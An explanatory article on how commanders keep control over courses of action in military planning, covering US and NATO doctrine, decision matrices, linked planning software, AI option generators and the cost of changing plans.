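# Human control over military courses of action in digitised planning systems

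## What is a course of action, and how does a headquarters produce one?

Military planning turns a mission into instructions that units can carry out. A headquarters usually does this by preparing several courses of action, or COAs. Each is a possible way of accomplishing the mission and states who does what, where, when and why. The commander can choose one, change one, combine parts of several or reject them all. Headquarters long presented these options on paper, and later on slides. Armies are now moving them into software that can recalculate a plan, simulate it and, in experimental systems, draft the options. Human control over planning concerns how this move affects the commander's choice.

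### Commander, staff, plan and order

A commander is the officer with legal authority over a force. The staff are the officers who analyse, draft and coordinate on the commander's behalf. One section follows the enemy, another the supplies, and another the movement of the force's own units. A staff officer may argue hard for an option, but only the commander can decide which one to adopt.

The commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose and desired end of an operation. The commander and staff judge plans against it, and subordinates use it to guide their decisions when a plan no longer fits events. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's main planning manual, links intent to mission command, a style of leadership that combines "centralised intent and decentralised execution".

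An operation order is often an operation plan that has taken effect. In NATO usage, a headquarters prepares a plan well in advance, and the plan becomes an order at a set time or on a signal. A course of action is an outline, less detailed than either, and the staff work out the details only after the commander has chosen it.

### Seven steps and a river

The US Army's procedure is the military decision-making process. The Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) divides it into seven steps, as does an older Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*. The governing text is now a separate manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (May 2022), and Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) refers staffs to it for the doctrine.

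In a hypothetical example, a division orders one of its brigades (a few thousand soldiers) to cross a river and take the high ground beyond it within 36 hours, so that a second brigade can pass through.

The process starts when the headquarters receives its mission. The staff gather maps, the division's order and the latest reports, and work out how much time they have. They also send the battalions a warning order, a short notice that lets them start fuelling vehicles before any plan exists. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO's rule of thumb is that each should use no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision. Here that means 12 hours, which leaves 24 for the battalions.

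The staff next carry out mission analysis, in which they establish what the division wants and what limits the brigade. The engineers have one floating bridge. An enemy battalion holds the far bank, with tanks about an hour away. The staff assume that the river will not rise, and they write this assumption down because the plan fails if it is wrong. Much of this information comes from running estimates, the assessments that each staff section keeps up to date for its own field. The commander then states the intent, which is to cross with enough strength left to hold the high ground against tanks.

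In the third step, course of action development, the staff sketch three options. The brigade could bridge the river at the town, where the roads are good but the enemy is waiting. It could pretend to cross at the town and build the bridge at night farther south, at the end of a farm track. Or it could build bridges at both places at once.

The staff can quickly rule out the third option because the brigade has only one bridge. The option isn't viable in the plain sense of the word, since nobody could carry it out with the fuel, time, forces and equipment available. NATO uses the word more broadly and sets five tests. An option must be feasible; its likely gains must justify the resources and losses involved; it must be complete and in line with doctrine; it must differ enough from the other options to be worth comparing; and it must accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance.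 The staff should repair an option that fails any of these tests, or drop it without presenting it. They have therefore narrowed the choice before the commander makes it. NATO partly offsets this by having planners show the commander their tentative options before working any out in detail.

The fourth step is course of action analysis, which the staff do mainly by wargaming. They play an option through against expected enemy actions, by hand or in simulation. NATO describes a cycle of action, reaction and counter-action, ideally run against both the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. In the example, the brigade puts a company across in the south, the officer playing the enemy sends tanks, and the brigade answers with artillery. During the wargame, somebody notices that the bridge trucks and the brigade's own tanks need the same farm track in the same hour.

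That sort of clash is easy to miss. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls observing an airborne infantry battalion training at Hohenfels, Germany, as it prepared a night attack on an urban area. The plan sent four companies down one route. The senior officers realised they had never decided the order of march only when a company commander asked about it at the end of the final rehearsal. Even so, NATO treats a wargame's results as pointing to risks and opportunities, not as validating or invalidating an option.

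Course of action comparison, the fifth step, often uses a decision matrix, a table that ranks the options on weighted criteria. For the river it might look like this, with scores from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) and the weighted score in brackets:

| Criterion | Weight | Cross at the town | Cross at the farm track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 3 (9) | 2 (6) |
| Protection from enemy fire | 2 | 1 (2) | 3 (6) |
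| Simplicity | 1 | 3 (3) | 1 (1) |
| Total | | 14 | 13 |

The town wins by a point. If the planners swap the weights of speed and protection, the farm track wins, 14 to 12, even though the river and the enemy are the same. The result depends on somebody's view of what matters most. The arithmetic also makes the result look more precise than it is, because the scores are judgements. The Army's manual itself contained errors in how to weight the criteria, which the Army corrected in a change issued in April 2016.

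The sixth step is course of action approval. The staff brief the commander on the options and recommend one. The commander then decides, and may set the total aside. Here the commander chooses the farm track, because under the intent, arriving with a strong force matters more than arriving early.

In the last step, the headquarters produces the orders, distributes them and hands over to the officers who will run the operation. The outline becomes long at this stage. The 2014 manual gives sample formats for 21 annexes, which cover subjects from the organisation of the force to engineers, medical matters, supply and the distribution list. The hour of the crossing may appear in many of them.

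### What the plan leaves open

Because events may not follow the plan, planners prepare branches and sequels. A branch is an option for a foreseeable change within the current phase, which NATO sums up as "what if?" A sequel is an option for the next phase ("what's next?"). If the enemy's tanks move south before the crossing, the brigade has a branch ready that moves the bridge back to the town. If the crossing goes well, a sequel covers how the second brigade passes through.

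A decision point is a time or place at which the commander expects to make a decision that the plan foresees, such as whether to use one of these options. In the example, it falls just before the bridge trucks leave the main road for the farm track, because turning them round after that would take most of the night. NATO suggests a table that lists, for each decision point, the earliest and latest time for the decision and the information the commander will need about enemy and friendly forces. Decision points matter for human control because planners use them to reserve choices for a person in advance.

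### Joint and NATO planning

The US joint process, for operations that involve more than one service, is almost the same. In the US Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook*, it starts with planning initiation and mission analysis, goes through the same four steps of developing, analysing, comparing and approving courses of action, and ends with developing a plan or order.

NATO's process also has seven steps. The larger difference is that a NATO commander's choice is final only within the headquarters. After the decision, a NATO operational headquarters writes a concept of operations, a concise statement of the chosen course of action, and sends it to the higher commander, who must approve it before the headquarters can finish the plan. The forces belong to the member states, which decide what to contribute and may place national restrictions on how their forces are used.

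In practice, planning is less orderly than in any of these diagrams. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an earlier handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, reported that units short of time often left out steps, and that over about a decade observers had seen a significant loss of the ability to plan in detail. Kuczynski introduced the centre's 2023 handbook as an attempt to reverse negative trends in training exercises. These are trainers' observations, without published counts, but they are consistent across eight years. Comparing planning software with "the human process" therefore frequently means comparing it with a shortened version.

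### Contingency planning and crisis planning

*All According to Plan* (Hammond, Dean and Delts, 2025) distinguishes contingency planning from crisis planning. In contingency planning, planners set long-term goals in advance, make assumptions about a possible conflict and follow a structured procedure. For the most complex cases, they produce a full operation plan. When the conditions for executing that plan are met, the staff break it down into operation orders for the units at each level and move to crisis planning, which is quicker and less structured. The commander then has to find the most suitable course of action from current information, often because an assumption in the contingency plan has failed.

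Doctrine writers have been less sure that "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning are different things. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* dropped both terms because the two use the same process. NATO speaks of advance and response planning, which it says differ only in the time available and in how soon the product is used. The steps are the same, but a headquarters with two years can wargame every option, while one with 12 hours may wargame one, or none.

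An old contingency plan for the river brigade might assume that the bridge at the town is standing. The enemy has blown it up, so the brigade has to re-plan, which means changing or replacing a plan after work on it has begun. According to Hammond and colleagues, planning teams now spend most of their time and attention on crisis planning, at the expense of long-term planning.

### Four kinds of planning tool

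"Digital planning" covers tools that do quite different jobs, and they bear on the commander's choice in different ways.

Shared documents and maps are the oldest planning tools and still the most common. Hammond and colleagues describe US plans as kept in Microsoft Office and PDF files, with the discussion scattered over emails, slides and shared drives. Staff use these files at every step, from the first warning order to the final annexes, but only as a record. A crossing time on a slide is just text, so someone has to copy it into the next file or into the systems that units use in the field, which is slow and can introduce errors.

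A linked data model, or updatable planning model, instead stores the plan's units, tasks, times, places and supplies as connected objects. If a planner changes the hour of the crossing, the model updates the artillery timetable and fuel deliveries that depend on it. These models are most useful in mission analysis, where they can draw on current data about terrain, weather and unit readiness; in developing a course of action; and in producing and revising orders. They also make it practical to keep a living plan, which the staff keep current by regularly checking its assumptions and data. Hammond and colleagues work on planning software at a US Army Corps of Engineers laboratory, so they describe these benefits as developers. They concede that no such planning tool is yet in wide use.

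Simulations are used mainly in the fourth step. They calculate how an option might unfold, for example how long a column would take to cross a bridge or what losses to expect under fire. NATO treats this kind of mathematical analysis as a useful but optional addition to wargaming. According to its manual, the results show only trends and are no better than the input data, and the models simplify reality, especially when the two sides fight in very different ways.

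The newest tools generate courses of action. For example, COA-GPT, an experimental platform from the US Army's research laboratory, uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to produce and compare them. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that the platform was used in a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Leaders can direct the system by drawing on a shared map, which is meant to help them convey intent clearly to machines across a scattered team, a problem that the programme manager, Amar Marathe, singles out. A tool like this most directly affects the third and fifth steps.

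Simulations and option generators are both decision-support systems, software that informs or proposes decisions which a person is meant to take. They affect control over plans differently, because a simulation tests an option that somebody already had in mind, while a generator helps to fill the list from which the commander chooses. The commander cannot easily notice that an option is missing from that list. One product may well do both, since the platform that Hammond and colleagues propose would combine mapping, modelling, wargaming and the sending of orders.

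### In the loop and on the loop

When a person is "in the loop", an automated system acts only after that person approves. When a person is "on the loop", the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, so the action goes ahead unless the person stops it.

Some systems go further than either. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) describes a "Predict-Act" pattern in which algorithms forecast events and trigger a response when their confidence passes a set threshold, with no human input at that moment. White proposes that commanders exercise control beforehand by setting the thresholds, stress-testing the algorithms and building in automatic cut-offs. The article is about split-second choices in combat, where there may be no time to ask anyone, whereas a brigade with 12 hours to reach a decision usually has time.

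In the seven steps, the commander is in the loop at course of action approval because the staff need a decision before they can write the order. For later changes, the commander may instead be on the loop. For example, if the bridge trucks run late on the night of the crossing, the planning model might delay every dependent timing by 40 minutes and send the new schedule to the battalions unless someone objects.

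## What may a commander do with the courses of action presented?

After the staff's decision briefing, a commander under NATO doctrine may accept a course of action in full, accept it with modifications, merge two or more, or order the staff to develop a new one. The approval step in the U.S. Army's 2014 manual doesn't list merging, but it allows the commander to modify a course of action, reject them all, or give the staff an entirely different one. NATO's list is current, while the 2014 manual is no longer in force and is useful here mainly for its detail.

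The staff's recommendation does not bind the commander in either case. NATO expects the commander to weigh it against a "personal estimate, experience and judgement". Since January 2019, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, the web page for US joint manuals, has described joint doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount in all situations. A US joint commander may therefore depart from the planning procedure as well as from the staff's recommendation.

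### What happens after each decision

Under the Army's 2014 manual, if the commander accepts an option, the commander issues final planning guidance, which includes the risk the commander will accept, and the staff send subordinate units a warning order with the mission, the intent, their main tasks and a timeline. If the commander rejects every option, the staff return to the third of the seven steps and start developing courses of action again. If the commander changes an option or supplies a new one, the staff must wargame it and present the results and a recommendation.

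The staff should repeat the wargame for an option assembled from parts they have already tested, as the river crossing shows. Suppose the brigade commander likes the farm track for the assault but wants the second brigade to have the good roads at the town. The obvious way to combine the two is to build the bridge at the farm track by night, seize the far bank, and then move the bridge to the town. For some hours, though, the engineers would be dismantling the brigade's only bridge while the leading battalions faced enemy tanks with only the river behind them. Neither original option included this period, so wargaming each of them, however thoroughly, would not have exposed the problem.

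NATO asks for less at this point. Its staff adjust the chosen option to the commander's final guidance and check again that its likely gains justify its costs. The Army's rule is safer for a merged option but harder to follow in a hurry because of the work a wargame involves. NATO's list of what a wargame needs includes a chart of the phases, a timeline, a draft plan for monitoring risks, and a synchronisation matrix, which is a table of what each part of the force does in each phase.

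After choosing a course of action, the commander has one more chance to intervene. Under the Army's manual, the commander approves the finished plan or order before the staff send it out, unless that authority has been delegated. Commanders normally sign only the main order, not its attachments, though they should review the attachments before signing. The staff also compare the attachments with the intent and the main order and correct any discrepancies, a check that commanders rely on heavily when they are short of time.

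### Intervening before the decision briefing

Commanders can intervene with less effort before the briefing than during it, sometimes before any course of action exists.

NATO expects the commander to take part personally in mission analysis and to validate its results. The commander then gives the planners guidance, which should name the enemy actions they must consider, set the criteria for choosing among options, and broadly describe the options the commander wants to see. The commander's initial intent also identifies which risks the commander does and does not accept. The Marine Corps has a similar arrangement. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a planning chart from the Marine Corps Association, shows the commander's intent and the guidance for developing courses of action as results of the first step.

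By giving guidance of this kind, the commander rejects some courses of action in advance. If the brigade commander tells the staff to avoid any crossing that the enemy battalion can fire on directly, they will discard the town as an option before anyone has drawn it on a map. This saves a good deal of work, but the commander never sees how the town would have compared, which is a loss if the guidance was hasty.

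The next opportunity comes when the planners present their tentative options. A NATO commander may then rule options out, add some, alter parts of them, or change the selection criteria. This is also the natural time to combine options, because the combination goes into the wargame with the others, while one ordered at the decision briefing needs a separate wargame. In a training module from Marine Corps University, between the options briefing and the wargame, a fictional commander tells the planners to expect requests to modify a course of action or combine two.

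The Army's 2014 manual also allows the commander to modify any option during the wargame, and the chief of staff must point out at the decision briefing what the wargame changed. NATO sees the main value of wargaming in letting the commander and staff visualise the operation. A commander who was in the room when the bridge trucks met the tanks on the farm track will know which part of the plan to question later, while one who only reads a line about "movement coordination" in the summary may not.

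The staff's screening of options also depends on what the commander wrote at the start. Elsewhere in the Marine Corps University module, the chief of staff expects planners to check continually that each proposal fits the mission and the commander's intent. Planners have to guess if the intent is vague, and they may produce three versions of one idea if it is very restrictive. Software that drafts options from a written intent has the same problem, and it is less likely than a staff officer to ask the commander what the intent meant.

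### The decision matrix, worked through

A sample decision matrix in the Army's 2014 manual shows how much the choice can depend on a few small numbers. It compares two options on five criteria. "Fires" means artillery and other weapons that strike from a distance, "mass" means concentrating force where it matters most, and "civil control" concerns order among the local population. Unlike the scores in the river example, these numbers are ranks, so 1 is best and the lowest total wins.

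| | Simplicity | Manoeuvre | Fires | Civil control | Mass | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Option 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

To get each total, the staff multiply every rank by the weight above it and add the results. Option 1 comes to 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 11. Option 2 comes to 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 10, so it leads by a point.

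With only two options, the one that loses on a criterion scores higher than the winner by exactly that criterion's weight. Option 1 loses on simplicity, manoeuvre and fires, whose weights add up to 4. Option 2 loses on civil control and mass, whose weights add up to 3. Option 1's total is therefore one point higher. This method is a weighted vote among five criteria. It ignores margins, so an option that is slightly simpler gets the same credit as one that is vastly simpler.

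These are the totals after some changes that a reasonable planner might make:

| Change to the sample | Option 1 | Option 2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | Option 2 |
| Weight on mass raised from 2 to 3 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Weight on mass raised from 2 to 4 | 13 | 14 | Option 1 |
| Manoeuvre dropped as a criterion | 7 | 8 | Option 1 |
| A weak third option added | 11 | 12 | Option 1 |

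The last row is odd because adding an option that nobody would choose reverses the order of the other two, although neither of them has changed. Under the Army's method, the staff rank the options on each criterion from 1 to however many there are. Suppose they add a third option that is worse than option 1 on every criterion, and worse than option 2 on everything except mass. Option 2 drops from second to third on mass, which has a weight of 2, so its total rises from 10 to 12. This puts it behind option 1, which stays at 11. The third option finishes last with 19. Elections that add up voters' rankings have the same weakness.

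So the person who sets the criteria and weights shapes the choice, and under a ranking method so does the person who decides which losing options stay on the list. That matters more when software can generate extra options with almost no effort. Scoring each option separately, as in the river example, removes the influence of the losing options, but the result is still sensitive to the weights. The method of comparison can therefore affect which option comes out ahead. NATO lets the commander choose among free text, one-word grades, numerical scores, ranks, and pluses and minuses.

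On paper, the commander controls both the criteria and their weights. In the Army's version, the commander approves the criteria at the mission analysis briefing, then adjusts or approves the weights that the chief of staff first estimates. In planning software, a developer may have set default weights long before the mission existed. A commander who never looks at them adopts the developer's view of how much mass matters compared with simplicity.

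Army doctrine warns planners against drawing conclusions from the matrix totals, because they are calculated from subjective weights. It says that comparing the options one criterion at a time is probably more useful. The commander may accept the matrix result or choose another option on personal judgment.

The manual's own sample happens to support the warning. Just before the matrix, the manual lists the advantages and disadvantages of two options, also numbered 1 and 2. In that list, option 2 can move quickly to establishing civil control, while option 1 has limited resources for it. Yet the matrix ranks option 1 first on civil control, a discrepancy that someone reading only the totals could not notice. The two tables may not be meant to match, but if they describe the same options, the ranking is the wrong way round, and correcting it gives option 2 a lead of 12 to 9. Raising the weight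 on mass to 4 would then no longer put option 1 ahead.

### Limits on the authority

Earlier decisions by others limit the commander's choices. At NATO's operational level, which links political and strategic aims to the fighting, planning starts only after higher authorities have selected a military option. The operational commander can influence that selection only by advising the strategic commander.

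The Army's 2014 manual also requires a commander to get the higher commander's approval before accepting any risk that might imperil the higher commander's mission. The farm track is the slower way across the river, and if a late arrival would wreck the division's plan, the brigade commander can't accept that risk without the division commander's approval.

Law and policy also limit the commander's choice. The possible limitations NATO lists include international law, treaties, the operation's mandate, national restrictions on the use of forces, and decisions by political or military authorities. The intent must respect the law and address the protection of civilians. In the Army's procedure, a legal officer advises on each option that the staff wargame, including on the rules of engagement (the rules on when the force may fight and how) and the treatment of non-combatants. A commander who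 merges options at the briefing and orders the result at once skips both the legal and the military review, which is another reason to wargame a merged option first.

Physical limits also restrict the commander's choices. A brigade commander with only one bridge who wants to cross at both places at once can only ask the division for a second and find out whether it could arrive in time.

### Formal authority and usable authority

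The authority described so far is formal and comes with the commander's post. The commander may not be able to use it on a given night.

The commander may reject every option, but doing so becomes very difficult late in planning. The brigade has 12 hours to reach a decision. If the staff brief the commander in the eleventh hour, rejection sends them back to the third step with an hour left. The commander could take more time, but only out of the battalions' 24 hours. Most commanders in that position would accept the recommendation or make a small change to it. How difficult rejection is depends partly on how quickly the staff can rework a plan.

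In urgent situations, NATO allows the commander to narrow the choice further by telling the planners to develop a single course of action. This is sensible if the alternative is no plan at all. At the decision briefing, the commander can then approve, amend or refuse that one option, and refusing it leaves the headquarters without a course of action.

Having time to decide doesn't help a commander who doesn't understand the options. Under the Army's manual, the decision briefing covers the assumptions behind the options, a summary of each wargame, and the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each option. NATO wants the presentation to be short but detailed enough to show the main issues. These aims conflict, and a tired staff will usually choose brevity. Disagreement among the staff is probably the most important thing to keep in the briefing. If the staff can't agree on a recommendation,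 the chief of staff chooses one, so a single confident recommendation may conceal an even split. The manual advises the staff to tell the commander about any significant disagreement and discuss it if necessary. This is good advice because the commander can learn where the plan might fail from a supply officer's objection, but not from a total of 10 against 11.

Kuczynski writes that the process works only if the commander is involved and the staff have mastered it, which takes time and training. Observers at the Army's training centres consistently report that units do better when they have practised the process beforehand. This evidence is about planning as a whole and doesn't show how often a better-prepared commander overrules the staff. But it's hard to see how a commander could use that power well if the headquarters has skipped half the steps.

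The commander also needs a second option that the headquarters could really carry out. NATO requires the options to differ, but staff who already have a favourite can meet that test with an alternative that is plainly worse, leaving the commander a choice in form only. The Army's 2014 manual provides some protection. A red team, a staff section that looks at plans from the enemy's and other outside points of view, gives the commander an independent way to explore alternatives. The intelligence officer, who plays the enemy in the wargame, is supposed to try realistically to win. If that officer goes easy on the favourite, the alternatives will look weaker than they are.

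An alternative can also become harder to choose because the staff have prepared it less. The Army's wargame recorders take notes in preformatted forms so that the staff can write part of the order before planning is complete, which saves hours. But if the staff do this mainly for the option they expect the commander to choose, its order will be half written by the time of the briefing, while the other option will still be only an outline. The commander will know that choosing the less developed option means sending the order out later.

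It is difficult to judge a commander's control by counting how often the commander overrules the staff. Two brigade commanders might both approve the recommended option without changes for different reasons. One gave careful guidance at the start, dropped a weak option early, watched the wargame and had a second workable plan available. This commander had little left to change because the changes had been made earlier. The other first saw the slides 20 minutes before the battalions needed their order and had no practical way to change anything. If the recommendation came from software, a commander may also have approved it simply out of deference to the machine.

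NATO advises commanders to explain the reasons for their decision, including the risks they accept. This would help to tell such cases apart if staff recorded the explanation. A useful record would also include when the commander first saw the options, what they had already removed or altered, and whether the headquarters could still have carried out the second-choice option.

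## What does it cost to change a plan, and how does an updatable model alter the cost?

A commander can reject a plan only if the staff have time to produce another. Operation Plan 1003, the US contingency plan for invading Iraq, took too long to change, as Klein, a war planner on the US Joint Staff, describes in *Adaptive Planning* (2007). In November 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, reviewed the plan with General Tommy Franks, whose command would carry it out. It was essentially a repeat of the 1991 Gulf War, with a slow build-up of supplies for a force of 500,000. The plan dated from 1996 and had been updated in 1998, but its assumptions were badly out of date. Rumsfeld wanted alternatives, and asked how the plan would work at short notice and how it would change if the president accepted more risk. A complete rewrite would take months, and no other plan was ready.

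Hammond and colleagues report that updating the plan took about 16 months, but they also describe this as the time it took to "update and execute" the plan. Sixteen months is the interval between the November 2001 meeting and the invasion in March 2003, so the figure probably includes shipping, troop movements and waiting for political decisions, as well as staff work. Hammond and colleagues blame much of the delay on copying from documents into field systems, but they don't say how many of the 16 months the copying took.

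Klein worried as much about limited choice as about slow planning. Planning for a contingency took up to 24 months, and political leaders who joined at the end of the cycle had only one military option to consider.

### The living plan

Rumsfeld ordered an overhaul, which became the Adaptive Planning initiative. A study in 2004 set its goals, and roadmaps followed in 2005 and 2008. The initiative's central idea was the living plan, which, in Klein's description, planners would connect to current sources on intelligence, unit readiness and transport. Triggers would alert them when a critical condition changed, and they would then refine, adapt, terminate or execute the plan. The most important plans would be reviewed at least every six months, even without an alert. Planners would also write branches and sequels along with the main plan instead of after it, so leaders would have several options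 ready.

Price (2012), an Air Force officer trained in joint planning when the Adaptive Planning initiative launched, judges in *The Downfall of Adaptive Planning* that it failed "by almost any measure". An early mandate to halve the two-year planning cycle did not last. Most of the promised software never appeared, and in 2009 the Pentagon ended one of the tools that worked. Price's main objection is that the developers tried to speed up the existing procedure without asking whether it produced good ideas.

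His article is an opinion piece, but later estimates of planning time are similar. Terrance Westerfield, who ran a planning-software programme at a US Army Corps of Engineers laboratory, says in Defense Media Network's *Engineer Research and Development Center*, from 2016–17, that a contingency plan can take up to two years. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues, at the same laboratory, gave 24 to 36 months for a plan of today's size and complexity. These are round numbers from people who develop planning software and so have an interest in making the problem look serious. But nobody in this literature reports that the planning cycle has become shorter.

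The size of the plans explains part of the delay. According to Price, the prescribed format leads to documents of more than 1,000 pages, and the plans of subordinate and supporting commands can bring the total to tens of thousands. Changing one date in the main plan may affect many of those pages.

### What a linked model recomputes

The effect of a change in a linked data model depends on the kind of link between its objects. For example, the brigade commander at the river might delay the start of bridge-building at the farm track from 22:00 to 23:00.

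The simplest link is a shared value. The order, the artillery annex and the map all take the hour from the same object, so all three now show 23:00. Onebrief, a company that sells planning software to the US military, calls such objects Cards and advertises that a change to one appears in every product that uses it.

Other links involve a calculation. If the bridge takes four hours to build, the model moves its completion from 02:00 to 03:00 and delays the first tanks by an hour. A link can also express a limit, such as the farm track having room for only one column at a time. If the new timing puts the bridge trucks and the tanks on the track together, the software can mark the clash, but somebody still has to decide which column waits.

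Some dependencies are missing from the model. The staff may have chosen 22:00 because the fake crossing at the town would have drawn the enemy's attention by then. If nobody entered that link, the model will delay the bridge but leave the deception at its old time, without any warning.

The dependencies between a plan's tasks determine how far a change spreads, so a plan in which every task depends on one bridge takes a lot of work to change even with excellent software. According to *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), if one of *n* tasks fails at random, the average number that need rechecking is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *R* is the number of pairs in which one task depends on the other, directly or through tasks in between. In a single chain of 12 tasks, all 12 need rechecking if the first fails but only one does if the last fails, and the average is 6.5. If the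 12 tasks are split into three separate chains of four, the average is 2.5. These figures are upper limits, because a good substitute for the failed task can make it unnecessary to recheck the tasks after it.

Joint Planning Services, a web application from the Corps of Engineers' research centre, is the best-documented public example of a linked planning tool. Planners draw courses of action on a shared map and link its elements to orders and phasing diagrams (Hammond and Delts, *Army Corps of Engineers Research Supercharges Operational Planning*). The application also retrieves current data on weather, terrain, ports, airfields and unit readiness. The research centre's podcast, Power of ERDC, puts the number of live data feeds in the dozens (*Joint Planning Services*, 2022).

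Several people can edit the same plan at once, which addresses a common source of error. When staff officers, or whole organisations in joint planning, email files to each other, they end up working from different versions. Hammond and Delts point out that many planning teams kept passing files around even though Microsoft Office has offered near-real-time shared editing since 2010. Some of the effort of changing a plan therefore comes from habit, which a new application won't remove by itself.

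The research centre is building a successor, Spearhead, to fit the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a programme that replaces separate systems for artillery, supplies and airspace with shared data. Spearhead will also connect to AI models that help generate and wargame options. Hammond and Delts, who work on the project, give no timings from before and after Spearhead's predecessor came into use. They mostly describe shared values and live data, and say little about automatic recalculation.

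Live updating also makes it harder to say what the commander approved. Joint Planning Services has "bookmarks", saved views of the map that change when the plan changes. They make briefings easier to prepare, but a view that the commander approved at 10:00 may show something different at 11:00. A headquarters that works this way needs to save the approved version with its underlying data and record later changes against it.

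### Where the hours go

Changing a plan takes seven steps. The staff edit the plan, update everything the change affects, and wargame the result, as Army doctrine requires when the commander modifies an option. The commander approves the revised plan, and the headquarters issues new orders. Subordinate units then redo their own plans, and finally people and vehicles move.

In an illustrative example with invented figures, a brigade has 24 hours and has spent 6 of them when the commander changes the crossing site. NATO's rule of thumb is that subordinates should get two thirds of the total time, which is 16 hours.

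| Cost of the change | With documents | With a linked model |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | 30 min | 10 min |
| Carrying the change through | 3 h | 10 min |
| Repeating the wargame | 2 h 30 min | 35 min |
| Approval | 30 min | 30 min |
| Issuing orders | 1 h 30 min | 5 min |
| **Total at brigade headquarters** | **8 h** | **1 h 30 min** |
| **Time left for the battalions** | **10 h** | **16 h 30 min** |

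The battalions get six hours less than they should with documents, and half an hour more than they should with the model. The last two costs, subordinates' re-planning and the movement of forces, have to fit into the time left over.

The time saved depends heavily on the wargame. If the wargame still takes two and a half hours, the change takes the brigade 3 hours 25 minutes even with the model, leaving the battalions 14 hours 35 minutes. To keep to the two-thirds rule, the brigade must either wargame much faster or skip the wargame.

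Approval takes half an hour in both columns, but its share of the total rises from a sixteenth to a third. A headquarters trying to save more time will notice this, but shortening approval would be a poor way to do it, because that half hour is when the commander exercises control.

There is little public evidence on how much work it takes to change a plan, or how much of it an updatable model saves. Onebrief advertises that its software sends plan data to the systems used in execution without anyone retyping it, which would reduce the work of issuing orders. Its chief executive, Grant Demaree, said in Onebrief's October 2026 press release that planning teams in the 4th Infantry Division had finished in minutes what used to take hours, but he didn't say what the task was. NATO ACT, the alliance's transformation command, tried the same product and published a favourable summary without any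 measurements.

The US Army is buying such tools anyway. In *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, Ceder (2026) reports contracts worth $93.6 million for applications in the Next Generation programme. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, a release from the summer of 2026, the general whose division tested the prototype calls it "functional but not optimized". Shared data plausibly removes hours of copying, but the wargame is the main reason to doubt that it removes most of the total time needed to change a plan.

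### The price of another wargame

Norway's defence research establishment built a prototype called SWAP to test whether simulation could let planners wargame with fewer resources. Planners draw a course of action on a digital map, and the software simulates it and reports the losses, time taken and supplies used. *Cloud-based decision support system for planning military operations* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in February 2019 with 52 final-year cadets from the Norwegian Military Academy.

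The cadets formed 17 groups, nearly all of three people. Every group planned two battalion operations, one with SWAP and the other with a large paper map, plastic overlays and wooden pieces. Roughly half the groups used SWAP first. Each group had two hours per operation and had to produce a short decision briefing with a recommended option and several alternatives. To save time, the researchers scripted a single enemy course of action. The cadets had seen a presentation of the software two days earlier and got 30 minutes to practise on the day.

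The groups learned to use the simulation easily and included its results in their briefings. One group reported that it would lose more engineers under one option than under the others. But the simulation ran at only about seven times real speed, so a ten-hour operation took almost an hour and a half to play through. The groups therefore couldn't simulate several options and still finish a briefing.

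Changing an option was slow too. When the cadets returned from the simulation to edit a plan, every unit went back to its starting position and condition, so testing a change to the last hour meant replaying all the hours before it. If they deleted a task, the software also deleted every task that followed it. Even so, SWAP was quick compared with the academy's normal simulator, on which each group spent 10 to 12 hours wargaming one chosen option.

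The trial doesn't show whether SWAP produced better plans or saved time overall. The researchers told the cadets that trying out the software mattered more than delivering a good briefing, and they call the comparison "somewhat unfair". The published results are mainly comments from the cadets, who were novices.

The researchers had not thoroughly validated the simulation either. Artillery had no effect, vehicles could drive through minefields, and clearing an obstacle always took an hour. Speed is probably the easier problem to solve, given how much computing has advanced since 2019. But a faster simulation with the same errors would still mislead the commander, and validating it requires evidence about how real units fight.

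### Cheap at the top, expensive below

Even with a linked model at brigade headquarters, battalions still have to study the new ground, work out their part and brief their companies. Sharing the model helps because battalions can follow the brigade's work and start planning before the order arrives. Seehuus and colleagues describe this kind of parallel planning as the least time-consuming arrangement. But battalions may also work on options that the commander later drops.

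Suppose the brigade has three battalions of four companies each, and each change of site requires two hours of re-planning by every battalion headquarters and one hour by every company. Ninety minutes of work at brigade then creates 18 hours of work for the units below. With documents, the brigade would hardly have time to make such a change twice. With the model, it might make changes at hours 6, 10 and 14. The last order would go out at hour 15½ and leave the battalions 8½ hours, which is less than they had after one slow change on paper. The battalions and companies would also have done 54 hours of re-planning, much of it for crossings that never took place.

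Some approvals depend on other organisations. Defense Media Network notes that, for a large contingency plan, US Transportation Command has to verify that the aircraft and ships are available. Software can send the request sooner, but it can't increase the number of ships. Circulating a plan faster also doesn't guarantee a useful review. Price complains that planners received hundreds of comments about things like misspelled words when they needed criticism of the concept.

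Movement is the hardest part of a plan to change. If the bridge trucks are already on the farm track, bringing them back takes most of the night, however quickly a new route appears on the screen. Klein's example is the Schlieffen Plan, the German war plan of 1914, which tied mobilisation to exact railway timetables. Stopping the trains once they were rolling would have caused mass disruption, so the plan left political leaders little room to negotiate. A linked model could have helped the German staff prepare a second timetable beforehand, but it would have been much less useful after the trains had left.

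### Repair the plan or start again?

If every change burdens subordinates, it matters how much of the old plan stays the same. Computer scientists have studied this as a choice between repairing the old plan and making a new one.

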